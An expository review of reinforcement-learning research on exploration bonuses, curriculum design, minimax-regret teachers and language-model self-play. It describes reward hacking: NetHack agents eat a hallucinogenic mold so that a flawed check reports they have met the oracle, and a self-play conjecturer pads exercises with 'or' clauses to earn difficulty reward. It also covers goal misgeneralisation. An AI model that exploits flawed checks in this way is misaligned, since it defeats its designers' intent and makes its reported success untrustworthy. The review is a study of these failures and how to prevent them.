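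Morere and Ramos suggest keeping the two rewards separate. Their agent learns a task value, Q, and an exploration value, U, and chooses the action with the highest Q + κU. In the example, leaving has Q = 10 and U = 5, and wandering has Q = 0 and U = 20. With κ = 1, the agent wanders. The user can set κ to zero at any moment, and the agent then leaves without further training. If a user wants an agent to explore during training and stop once it is delivered, being able to set κ to zero may be more useful than a theorem, as long as the agent has learned Q well.

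### An agent that dreamed of the oracle

All of these remedies treat the task reward as correct. An experiment in NetHack, a video game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters, shows what can happen when it isn't. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) built an exploration reward from a language model's judgments about the game.

NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from the games of earlier agents and formed 500,000 pairs. They asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair was a better sign of progress, or whether neither was. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b was

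e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The agent's intrinsic reward was this score divided by N³, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode. A second appearance therefore earned an eighth as much as the first. Messages in the lower half of the ranking earned nothing. The division was essential because without it, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that the software didn't let them use.

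Agents trained on this reward alone, without the game score, scored higher than agents trained on the score. The score-trained agents hurried down the dungeon, where deeper levels bring points and stronger monsters. The agents trained without the score fought more, gained experience and lived longer. They killed their own pet in 33% of games, although with wide variation, while the score-trained agents, which gained points by doing so, killed theirs in 99%. Agents trained on both rewards scored highest.

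The instructions to Llama 2 mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs, so the reward already contained a good deal of information about the task, unlike the earlier curiosity formulas. When Klissarov and colleagues removed those hints, the agents still played well, but their scores were clearly lower.

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The software gave the agent a reward of 50 for standing near her. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without examples of human play. Agents with the combined exploration and task rewards succeeded about 30% of the time.

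When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agents did it, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents had learned another way to collect the reward:

1. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. They killed it and ate the corpse, which made them hallucinate. In this state, monsters appear on the screen as other creatures.
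3. They found another monster and didn't attack it, even if it attacked them.
4. If they lived long enough, the monster would at some point look like the oracle. The software checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it declared the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately produce unwanted behaviour together. Agents trained only on the task reward never learned the trick. The intrinsic reward trained the agents to survive and fight, and the task reward led them to use those skills on the mold.

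They also tried a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and say which message was more likely to show improvement. Agents trained with the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task, so a designer who compared the two prompts only on that task would not have seen that they could lead to different behavior.

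Finally, they corrected the task so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents with both rewards still succeeded, but less often.

### How much was the task reward to blame?

The flawed check caused much of the problem. In the 20-step example, the bonus pulled the agent away from a correct task reward, whereas here the agent pursued an incorrect task reward very effectively. The messages probably had little influence, because a new message that scored one standard deviation above average added 0.1 to the agent's reward, while the oracle added 500.

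The remedies above would therefore not have prevented the trick. EIPO requires an agent to match the highest task return it has found, and hallucinating provides a high return. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the task reward, including any that exploit an error in it. Only a better check removes the incentive to hallucinate, and the corrected version did this without making the task hopeless.

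Still, the check was just as flawed with the reworded prompt, and the agents given that prompt looked for the real oracle. So the exploration reward helped determine whether agents found the flaw during training, a question that Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not settle.

The term "misalignment by composition" may understate the task reward's own contribution to the cheating. Agents with only that reward didn't cheat, but they also made no meaningful progress on the task. They may have lacked the skill to survive until a yellow mold appeared. A more capable agent might have found the trick without any intrinsic reward. Agents whose intrinsic reward came from the largest version of Llama 2 completed the oracle task much more consistently than agents using the two smaller versions. If most of those completions were hallucinations, as they were in the main experiment, then using a model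 that was better at judging progress in the game also led to more cheating.

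## Can practice tasks teach an agent the wrong goal?

The NetHack agents could cheat because the software's check for the oracle was flawed. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the task reward is correct and there is no exploration bonus, because a teacher that creates practice tasks changes the environment in which the agent earns its reward.

### The box that was always yellow

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a version with one box that changes colour at random at every step. Pushing the box onto the goal earns 10 points if the box is yellow and loses 10 if it is blue, and every other step loses 0.1. The box is blue three quarters of the time. The best plan is to bring the box next to the goal, wait until it turns yellow and then push. The wait lasts three steps on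 average, so from that position the plan earns an average of 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 points.

A teacher might try to simplify the game by keeping the box yellow. But the colour is only a sign of a hidden variable that decides the reward, and this variable keeps changing behind the fresh paint. In the practice game, pushing the yellow box therefore earns on average

¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5

The agent learns never to push a yellow box, which is exactly wrong in the real game. A child would learn a similarly wrong lesson from practising at a pedestrian crossing where the light stayed green while the traffic stopped and started as usual.

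Li and colleagues detect such changes with a causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. They add a marker, τ, for the teacher's edit, with an arrow to whatever the teacher changes. The edit is safe for a given action if

τ ⊥ later rewards | the action, what the agent observes

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In other words, once we know what the agent sees and does, learning that the teacher has edited the task must not change our expectations about the reward. Moving the box's starting position passes this test, because the agent sees where the box is and the same push has the same result from there. Repainting the box fails it, because a push that earns 10 with an untouched yellow box loses 5 on average with a repainted one. Li and colleagues prove that after a safe edit, the best action stays the same in every situation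 that the best policies for the practice task and the real task both reach.

Safe edits can still do harm if they are applied in the wrong order. Li and colleagues construct a task with two decisions, where the best possible average score is 0.95. One practice task teaches the first decision correctly, and the agent then scores 0.55 on the real task. A second practice task teaches the second decision correctly but overwrites what the agent learned about the first, and the score falls to 0.5. Alternating between the two tasks doesn't help, because training on each one undoes what the agent learned from the other. The solution is to start with the last decision and work backwards, using only edits that are safe for every decision covered so far. In Sokoban, this means starting with the box next to the goal and gradually moving it further away.

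Li and colleagues tested four existing curriculum methods in three small games, allowing each method to change starting positions and colours. In Sokoban, 66% to 69% of the generated tasks were misaligned, meaning they involved an unsafe edit. In a maze where the colour of the goal mattered, 87% to 90% were misaligned. Agents trained with these curricula failed to learn the real tasks. When the same four methods were restricted to safe edits, all of them succeeded and did better than direct training on the real task.

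Each result comes from only five runs, in games built to contain a hidden cause. All such edits are safe if an agent can observe everything that directly affects its reward, but in many useful tasks it can't. A robot that clears tables, for example, can see a half-full glass but not whether the person drinking from it has finished. The method also needs someone to supply the causal diagram. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in unfamiliar domains and that the diagram may be wrong.

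### A teacher rewarded for regret

A test for harmful edits doesn't determine which harmless edits are worth practising. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, study environments that a developer has only partly specified, such as a maze where software places the walls, the goal and the starting point.

Placing everything in a maze at random rarely produces a layout that requires real navigation. If a teacher designs the maze and is rewarded when the student fails, it can collect its full reward by walling off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the teacher for regret, the gap between the best possible return in the maze and the student's return.

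The best possible return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second student. Both students attempt each maze several times, and the teacher's reward is

regret ≈ second student's best return − first student's average return

The second student receives the same reward as the teacher, so the two are allies, while the first student is rewarded for keeping regret low. Suppose that reaching the goal quickly earns more than reaching it slowly. The teacher might then face these choices:

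| Maze | Second student's best | First student's average | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze the first student can't solve | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze the first student can't solve | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher gets no reward for trivial or impossible mazes. It gets the most for the easiest maze that the first student fails and the second one solves. Once the first student has learned a short maze, the regret for that maze falls and a longer one becomes the better choice for the teacher, so the mazes get harder without anyone writing a schedule.

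Dennis and colleagues prove that the first student has a minimax-regret policy if it can't improve against the teacher and second student, and they can't jointly improve against it. Such a policy makes the largest regret over all the mazes as small as possible. Training may never reach a point where neither side can improve, so the proof describes an ideal outcome.

They tested the trained students on mazes that people had designed and that none of the students had seen.

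| Teacher | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for regret | 40% | 18% |
| Rewarded for the student's failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from five training runs with ten attempts each. The students trained on regret still failed most of the time, but they had learned something about navigation that the others mostly hadn't.

Unlike novelty, regret is calculated from the user's reward. A teacher that measures regret correctly gains nothing by proposing a screen of random noise, because neither student can earn reward by watching it. It also gains nothing by proposing a game of guessing the flips of a fair coin, because no policy can do better than chance. A task that earns no reward under the user's reward function produces no regret, however much a student could learn from it.

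Regret doesn't include the weights w(m), though. A minimax-regret teacher picks the maze where the student's regret is highest, however often the user will face it. Practice therefore reflects what the user rewards, but not which situations the user is likely to meet.

### The mouse and the cheese

Seeking out rare situations can be useful, because they are sometimes the only ones that reveal what an agent has learned. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In most of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned "go to the cheese" and one that has learned "go to the corner" behave identically in those mazes. If the user later puts the cheese somewhere else, the second mouse still navigates skilfully, but it goes to the empty corner.

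This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward was correct in every maze, but too few of the practice mazes distinguished the two goals.

The theory uses four numbers, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- α is the share of training mazes that separate the two goals.
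- β is the share of such mazes in deployment, when the user puts the mouse to work.
- C is a loss that some ideal corner-seeker exceeds in each separating maze.
- ε is the error that training tolerates, since real training stops short of perfection.

V(π) is the average return of policy π for finding cheese, and V* is the best possible average. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of mazes. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that pursues the corner perfectly and satisfies both

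V_train(π) ≥ V*_train − ε and V_deploy(π) < V*_deploy − βC

So the policy passes as good enough in training but loses more than βC in deployment. The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Every such policy satisfies

V_deploy(π) ≥ V*_deploy − ε

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes and in every deployment maze, so β is 1. Suppose also that training tolerates an average loss of 0.01 and that C is 0.5. A mouse that loses 0.6 whenever the cheese is outside the corner has an average training loss of 0.006, so ordinary training can accept it. In deployment it loses 0.6 every time, which is more than the 0.5 in the theorem.

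A regret-maximising teacher would find the same mouse's weakness and give it only separating mazes. The mouse's regret would then be 0.6, whereas a minimax-regret policy with a tolerance of 0.01 can lose at most 0.01 in any mixture of mazes the teacher can build.

The first theorem shows only that ordinary training permits the corner-seeker. Training might still produce a mouse that seeks the cheese, for instance because its neural network recognises cheese more easily than a corner. The second theorem assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze and that the teacher can build the mazes used in deployment. It allows for an imperfect teacher. If the teacher's mazes always come within η of the highest possible regret, the guaranteed maximum loss grows from ε to ε + η.

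Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a teacher that minimises the mouse's return. Like the teacher that walls off the goal, it can choose mazes where no path leads to the cheese, and the mice it trained weren't competent in any maze, even the easy ones.

### How the trained mice behaved

They then trained mice in three games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so a mouse could learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Most practice levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

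With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, surprisingly many levels had to separate the intended goal from the wrong one. In the corner and key games, mice kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels did so. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The mice that failed still did well on the usual levels, and on the test levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish.

The regret-based methods stored levels where the mouse's estimated regret was high and used them for practice. Of these methods, PLR could only repeat earlier levels, while ACCEL also made altered copies of them, for instance by moving a wall. Both usually raised the share of separating levels far above that in the original mixture. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced mice that went to the cheese when 1% of the original levels separated the goals, and some did so with fewer.

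Abdel Sadek and colleagues got their best results from ACCEL when they gave it the exact regret, calculated from the best route through each level. It was robust in all three games at every positive share of separating levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. With no separating levels at all, it succeeded only when its alterations could move the cheese away from the corner.

In practice, nobody can give a teacher the exact regret for a complicated task. When ACCEL estimated regret from the mouse's own results, it did worse in the key game than ordinary random training. Even in the corner game, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mice in one maze with the cheese in 122 different places, some mice found it almost everywhere but ignored it in a few spots.

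The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to run, about 80 minutes compared with 40 in the two cheese games, because they needed extra attempts to score the levels. The comparison gave each method the same number of learning steps but didn't account for this extra time. But much longer ordinary training helped only slightly in the dish game, so the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

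### A teacher that misjudges regret

The estimate that failed in the key game was the highest return any attempt had achieved on a level, minus the current mouse's average return. It works only if some attempt has scored well on that level. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese in a maze where a good mouse would earn 0.9. The true regret is 0.9, but the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for an impossible maze. The teacher then discards the maze that would have corrected the mouse. In the key game, chests were rare in the separating levels, so a mouse was unlikely to score well on them by accident.

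PAIRED's second student doesn't necessarily solve this. If both students have learned to run to the corner, both score zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so the teacher gets no reward for setting tasks that expose the mistake.

Luck causes the opposite error. If the second student guesses a fair coin flip five times, its best score is almost always 1, while the first student's average is about 0.5. PAIRED's formula then gives an average regret of 0.47, although the true regret is zero. The curriculum can therefore select the coin task because of this estimation error, even though using regret was supposed to exclude it.

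In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two regret estimates that many current methods use. They trained a simulated robot to reach a target using distance sensors, then collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. If the estimates worked, they should have helped identify levels where the robot could still improve.

One estimate of regret subtracts the robot's forecast of its return from its highest return so far. This estimate was unrelated to how much the robot could still learn from a level, and it rose slightly with the robot's success rate. The other estimate measures how far results exceed the forecast. It was weakly related to what the robot could still learn, but so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored highly. As a result, much of the practice went to tasks the robot could already do.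 Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the forecasts are poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. True regret worked well as a guide for choosing levels where they could calculate it.

They propose going back to levels of intermediate difficulty. Their method tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Half of the practice levels come from these 1,000 and half are random. This did better than PLR and ACCEL in four sets of environments. One of the tests took 10,000 random solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the ones where it did worst.

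This is good evidence that a simple score can train more capable agents than a badly estimated regret, but not that the agents learn the right goal. A corner-seeking mouse that never reaches cheese elsewhere has p = 0 in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so those mazes also score zero for intermediate difficulty. The random half of the practice would still include some of them, but may include too few if they are as rare as in the mouse experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet studied this kind of score in connection with goal misgeneralisation.

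### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Both theorems assume the reward is reliable in the separating levels, where designers have had the least chance to check it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in such corner cases.

Suppose a regret-maximising teacher could design dungeons for the NetHack oracle task. If the second student discovered that it could get the reward of 50 by eating a yellow mold and hallucinating, and the first student didn't know this trick, dungeons with yellow molds would produce a regret of about 50. The teacher would build more and more of these dungeons until the first student learned the trick too. In random dungeons, yellow molds might have been so rare that the first student never learned it.

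The minimax-regret guarantee makes things worse when the designer's reward function is flawed. A minimax-regret policy comes close to the best possible return in every level for whatever reward function the designer supplies, so if the best return comes from a trick, the policy has to use the trick. Searching for rare, high-regret situations therefore corrects an agent's misunderstanding of a good reward function, but it also teaches the agent to exploit the errors in a bad one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty, but they didn't test this.

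### When the agent can't see what matters

Now suppose the reward is right and the teacher calculates regret exactly, but the agent can't see something that affects the result. The cheese is behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse can open only one. A mouse that knew the right door would always earn 1. This mouse can only guess, so its expected regret is at least 0.5, however long it trains.

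A teacher that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep choosing the doors. The mouse might also lose 0.3 in some open mazes where it could learn to lose nothing, but it would get no practice there because 0.3 is less than the 0.5 it loses with the doors. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman et al., 2024) calls this stagnation. Its refinement fixes the agent's behaviour in the levels where regret can't fall any further, then minimises the worst regret in the remaining ones.

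Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee weakens accordingly. For an agent that can't see everything, the largest possible loss in deployment is

ε + g

where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. If the user's mazes have no closed doors, g is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.01, the mouse could lose up to 0.51, so the guarantee is hardly better than none.

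An agent can also misjudge how often a hidden event happens. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a bridge and a longer road before it can see whether the bridge is icy. The bridge earns 1 when clear and 0 when icy, and the road always earns 0.8. Ice forms on 5% of days, so the bridge earns 0.95 on average, and the user wants the robot to take it.

If the robot always takes the bridge, its regret is 0.8 on icy days, so the teacher sends it out in the ice. If it always takes the road, its regret is 0.2 on clear days, and the teacher gives it those instead. The two are in balance when ice covers the bridge on 20% of practice days and the robot takes the bridge one time in five. The worst-case regret is then 0.16, the lowest achievable. But on the user's real days the robot earns

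0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.83

which is 0.12 less than it could. The formula for g gives the same number. Even a perfect policy has an average regret of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, because it can't see the ice coming, and 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

The robot has learned a sensible response to the climate it practised in, but that climate differs from the real one. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang et al., 2022) analyses this distortion. Letting hidden events occur at their real rate would avoid it, but the teacher would then lose control over part of the curriculum. The paper's method lets the teacher keep choosing levels and corrects the learning signal, so that the agent learns as if hidden events occurred at their real rate.

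Li and colleagues' test would flag the icy bridge for the same reason as the yellow box. In both cases, the teacher's edit changes what the agent should expect from an action, but the agent can't observe the change. Moving the cheese passes the test because the mouse can see where the cheese is. A teacher can therefore include such visible situations in practice at any frequency, but it needs a correction like Jiang and colleagues' if it changes how often the bridge is icy.

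## Do language models that write their own exercises stay on the user's problems?

In the mouse experiments, the teacher could only rearrange the parts of a maze. A language model can write any exercise that fits into words or code, and developers use this to keep training a model when they run short of human-written problems. The model writes an exercise, attempts it and learns from the result. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because writing an exercise and attempting it are different jobs.

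A model with this much freedom could easily drift into writing exercises unrelated to anything the user needs. Whether it does seems to depend mostly on what it is shown and what it is rewarded for.

### One model in two roles

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single language model to write and solve small programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. Given the program, the solver may have to predict the output 9 from the input 4, or find an input that produces 9. It may instead have to write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 4 and 9 or 1 and 3.

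The proposer usually sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new one. Python runs the program to get the right output, and the software rejects tasks that fail to run, look unsafe or give different results on different runs. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposer then earns a reward if the task is challenging for the solver but not impossible. The process starts from 256 simple, generic problems, and neither these problems nor the reward refers to what a user will later want from the model.

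R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) applies the same idea to questions whose answers a program can't simply compute. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes the loop, in which a questioner writes maths problems and a solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, although it can be wrong. The questioner earns a reward for problems that leave the solver uncertain, and a penalty for wording that repeats other problems in the same batch.

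Both rewards resemble the p(1 − p) formula for intermediate difficulty. *Absolute Zero* avoids one of that formula's problems, because a program with random output fails the check for consistent results. But neither reward depends on what the exercises are about.

This untargeted practice can still improve performance on other tasks. Mishra reports that *Absolute Zero* produced strong gains in mathematics although the model had practised only on code tasks it wrote itself. This is plausible, since a model that makes maths errors because it loses track of a step could benefit from tracing programs, whatever the programs compute.

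The gains from self-play have limits, though. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's early improvements often fade as self-play continues. *OpenSIR* (2025) reports that existing self-play methods fail on models that have already had thorough post-training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that such methods often do poorly when used to train search models for open-domain questions, because they lack varied data and tools. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that self-play without outside data often can't take a model far beyond what it could already do some of the time. Untargeted practice may therefore work mainly by making existing skills more reliable, which would explain why a well-trained model gains little from it.

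### Exercises for 3,323 theorems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-written exercises help a model prove a particular list of 3,323 theorems. Most were derived from a collection that runs from grade school to undergraduate mathematics, and all were in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. Bailey and colleagues had removed theorems that existing software proved easily and those that seemed false. They counted a theorem as solved if the model proved it at any point in training.

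Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters, served as solver, conjecturer and guide. Each round had four steps:

1. For every theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the conjecturer read the theorem and wrote one related but easier exercise.
2. The solver made eight attempts at every theorem and every exercise, and the compiler checked them.
3. The solver trained on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solved more than half the time.
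4. The conjecturer trained on a reward that multiplied an exercise's difficulty by a score from the guide.

The two parts of the reward were

difficulty = 1 − s

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. Difficulty counts as zero if every attempt failed or if the exercise was among the easiest 30% in its batch. The guide rates relevance to the unsolved theorem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the exercise has assumptions that the proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole guide score is zero.

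Some invented exercises show how the reward works:

| Exercise | Attempts that succeed | Difficulty | Guide score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and directly useful | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Useful but too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related but very tangled | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple but unrelated | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |

The unrelated exercise still earns two thirds as much as the useful one, because the guide score adds relevance to tidiness instead of multiplying the two. So the reward favours relevant exercises without requiring them. The conjecturer's instructions also encourage relevance by including the unsolved theorem and asking for something that would help prove it.

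Bailey and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the solver practised only on the theorems themselves. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems solved so far and estimated where it would level off. That level was about 7 percentage points higher with self-written exercises. The self-play system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved. This second comparison is biased towards self-play because it leaves out any theorems that only ordinary training solved, and because the self-play run was about twice as long.

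After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the small one had about 1,600 and was learning throughout.

### What happened without the target or the guide

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Bailey and colleagues removed them.

| How the solver got its exercises | Estimated ceiling or result |
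|---|---|
| Conjecturer sees an unsolved theorem, guide scores the exercise | 67.1% |
| Conjecturer sees an unsolved theorem, no guide | 65.5% |
| Conjecturer sees an unsolved theorem but never trains | Worse than both of the above, better than no exercises |
| Conjecturer sees no theorem, no guide | No better than no exercises |
| No exercises, ordinary reinforcement learning | About 60% |

The conjecturer that saw no theorem was told to write something interesting from any area of mathematics, and its reward depended only on difficulty. It wrote many exercises that were hard but solvable, yet the solver did no better on the 3,323 theorems than with no exercises. Neither this version nor the one with the 65.5% result used a guide, so the main difference between them was whether the conjecturer saw the user's unsolved problems.

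Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to contradict the gains that *Absolute Zero* achieved without any target. A broad benchmark contains many problems that a model nearly solves already, and general practice can help it solve them more reliably. Bailey and colleagues had removed the easy theorems, and their model had already trained extensively in Lean, so it probably had little left to gain from more untargeted Lean exercises.

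Without the guide, the conjecturer's exercises gradually got worse, even though it still received the unsolved theorems. More than 80% eventually had conclusions made of parts joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so surrounding one provable part with useless ones can make the statement harder to prove without adding any new mathematics. This probably explains why such exercises earned high rewards for difficulty. The solver had more usable exercises than in the guided version but proved fewer of the target theorems.

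The estimated ceiling is 1.6 points higher with the guide than without it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for their main run to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The guide's advantage is only slightly larger. If both ceilings are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Refitting one run also doesn't show how much a second run would have varied. The guided version did solve more theorems at every stage of training, which is better evidence that the guide helped than the estimated ceilings are. Even so, the version without the guide achieved most of the gain over ordinary training.

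During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the exercises, noted their flaws and changed the guide's instructions to give such exercises lower scores. The final instructions specifically penalise conclusions with many unrelated "or" clauses. The low share of "or" clauses in the guided run therefore shows that the penalty worked, but not that a language model would have detected the problem without human help. Anyone using the method in another field would probably have to read the exercises and find the flaws again.

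The version in which the conjecturer never trained avoided this decline, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of exercise that the conjecturer could write and then had little left to practise.

The loop can also fail because of the solver. With a different training method, the solver's answers became almost identical across attempts, so it solved most exercises either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the results were essentially the same as with no exercises.

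Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 theorems to be solved and found that more of the exercises for a theorem became usable as the solver got closer to proving it. They say one would expect this if the exercises were helping, but one would also expect it if the solver were getting better at everything, so the finding adds little to the comparisons above.

### Paying the teacher for the student's progress

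A guide has to judge in advance whether an exercise will be useful, whereas *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measures its usefulness afterwards. The study used maths problems that its model had failed in all 128 attempts. As Sundaram and colleagues point out, ordinary reinforcement learning stalls on such problems. The Craftax agents made no progress for the same reason when they practised only their target task.

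Jana and colleagues made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes exercises and the student trains on them. The student then tries some of the hard problems, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on them. They say the hard problems affect the teacher only through this reward.

This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of stepping stones. The reward depends only on how much an exercise helps with solving the user's problems, not on its difficulty or its resemblance to them. An exercise that looks nothing like those problems can therefore earn a high reward.

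Sundaram and colleagues compared rewarding measured progress on the hard problems with the kind of reward used in earlier self-play systems, which doesn't depend on that progress. They report that rewarding progress worked better and reliably avoided the instability and loss of variety common with the earlier rewards. The teacher could write useful exercises for problems that the model couldn't yet solve. An exercise's structure and clarity mattered more to the student than whether the teacher's answer was correct.

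The drawback is that progress on very hard problems is difficult to measure. Suppose a set of exercises raises the student's success rate on these problems from zero to 1%. A test of 100 attempts would still produce no successes about 37% of the time, and the teacher would then receive no reward for exercises that had worked. Jana and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that the student must be trained and tested repeatedly just to produce the teacher's reward.

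### Working back from problems that training can't solve

Jana and colleagues put the user's problems in the teacher's instructions instead of in its reward. From LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects new programming problems over time, they used 601 older problems for training and 216 newer ones for testing.

They first looked for training problems that their starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, failed in all 100 attempts and still failed at every saved stage of three ordinary training runs. They also removed problems that were solved by a version trained with *Absolute Zero*'s method or during one more training run. This left 146 problems, which they call goalposts.

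The teacher then writes exercises in pairs. It sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. Next it sees the lemma but not the goalpost, and writes a harder variant, called a lift. If p is the student's success rate, the teacher's rewards are

lemma: [4p(1 − p)]⁵, for p between 0.3 and 0.7

lift: 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹, for p between 0.1 and 0.5

and a penalty of 0.5 outside those ranges. A lemma that the student solves half the time earns the full reward of 1, and one that it solves 30% of the time earns 0.42. A lift earns 1 if the student solves it one time in ten, but only 0.03 if it solves it half the time. Jana and colleagues hide the goalpost at the second step so that the teacher builds on what the student can nearly do and doesn't just copy superficial features of the hard problem.

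They compared the model trained with guided self-play against the starting model and against models trained with *Absolute Zero*'s unguided self-play and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At 20 attempts, guided self-play scored 2.5% higher than unguided self-play. If that means percentage points, the gap is about five of the 216 test problems. Guided self-play did about as well as training on the real problems, and slightly better when the model had many attempts.

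The student also solved some of the goalposts, which no other method did. Jana and colleagues had chosen the goalposts because the other methods failed on them, so this comparison could only favour the new method, but solving problems that had resisted so much training is still meaningful. The 2.5% is a fairer measure of how much the guidance helped, because it comes from problems that weren't used in the selection. The method still requires real problems and substantial compute, since finding the goalposts took several training runs on those problems.

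Neither reward formula refers to the goalpost. The teacher is given the goalpost when it writes a lemma, but gets the same reward for any lemma of the right difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' version without a guide worked in much the same way, and its exercises turned into chains of "or" clauses during a very long run. Jana and colleagues add one protection, a filter that rejects near-duplicates of earlier exercises. This filter might not have stopped the "or" chains, because a model can join endless different statements with "or".

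### One problem at a time

Yoshiyama and colleagues target training as narrowly as possible, training a model for a single problem. In one example, the solver gets a list of whole numbers and a number K. For each number in the list, it has to choose K numbers from the list, including that one, so that their greatest common divisor is as large as possible. For the list 4, 6, 9, 12 and K = 2, the answer for 9 is 3, the greatest common divisor of 9 and 12.

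The proposer wrote three exercises that build up to this:

- Find the largest number that divides at least K numbers in the list.
- For every possible divisor, count how many numbers in the list it divides.
- For each number in the list, find its largest divisor that also divides at least K numbers in the list.

The last exercise is nearly the original problem, stated in a way that suggests how to solve it.

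The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Python checks the exercises, but training never uses a check on the original problem. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested this method on 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes but not reliably. The share of correct answers rose by 35 percentage points, mostly in the first ten of 50 training steps.

Targeted practice helped most on problems that the model could solve but usually got wrong. It made almost no difference on the nine problems that the untrained model solved in at most 10% of attempts. On problems where the model's most common answer was already correct, taking a majority vote did slightly better than the training.

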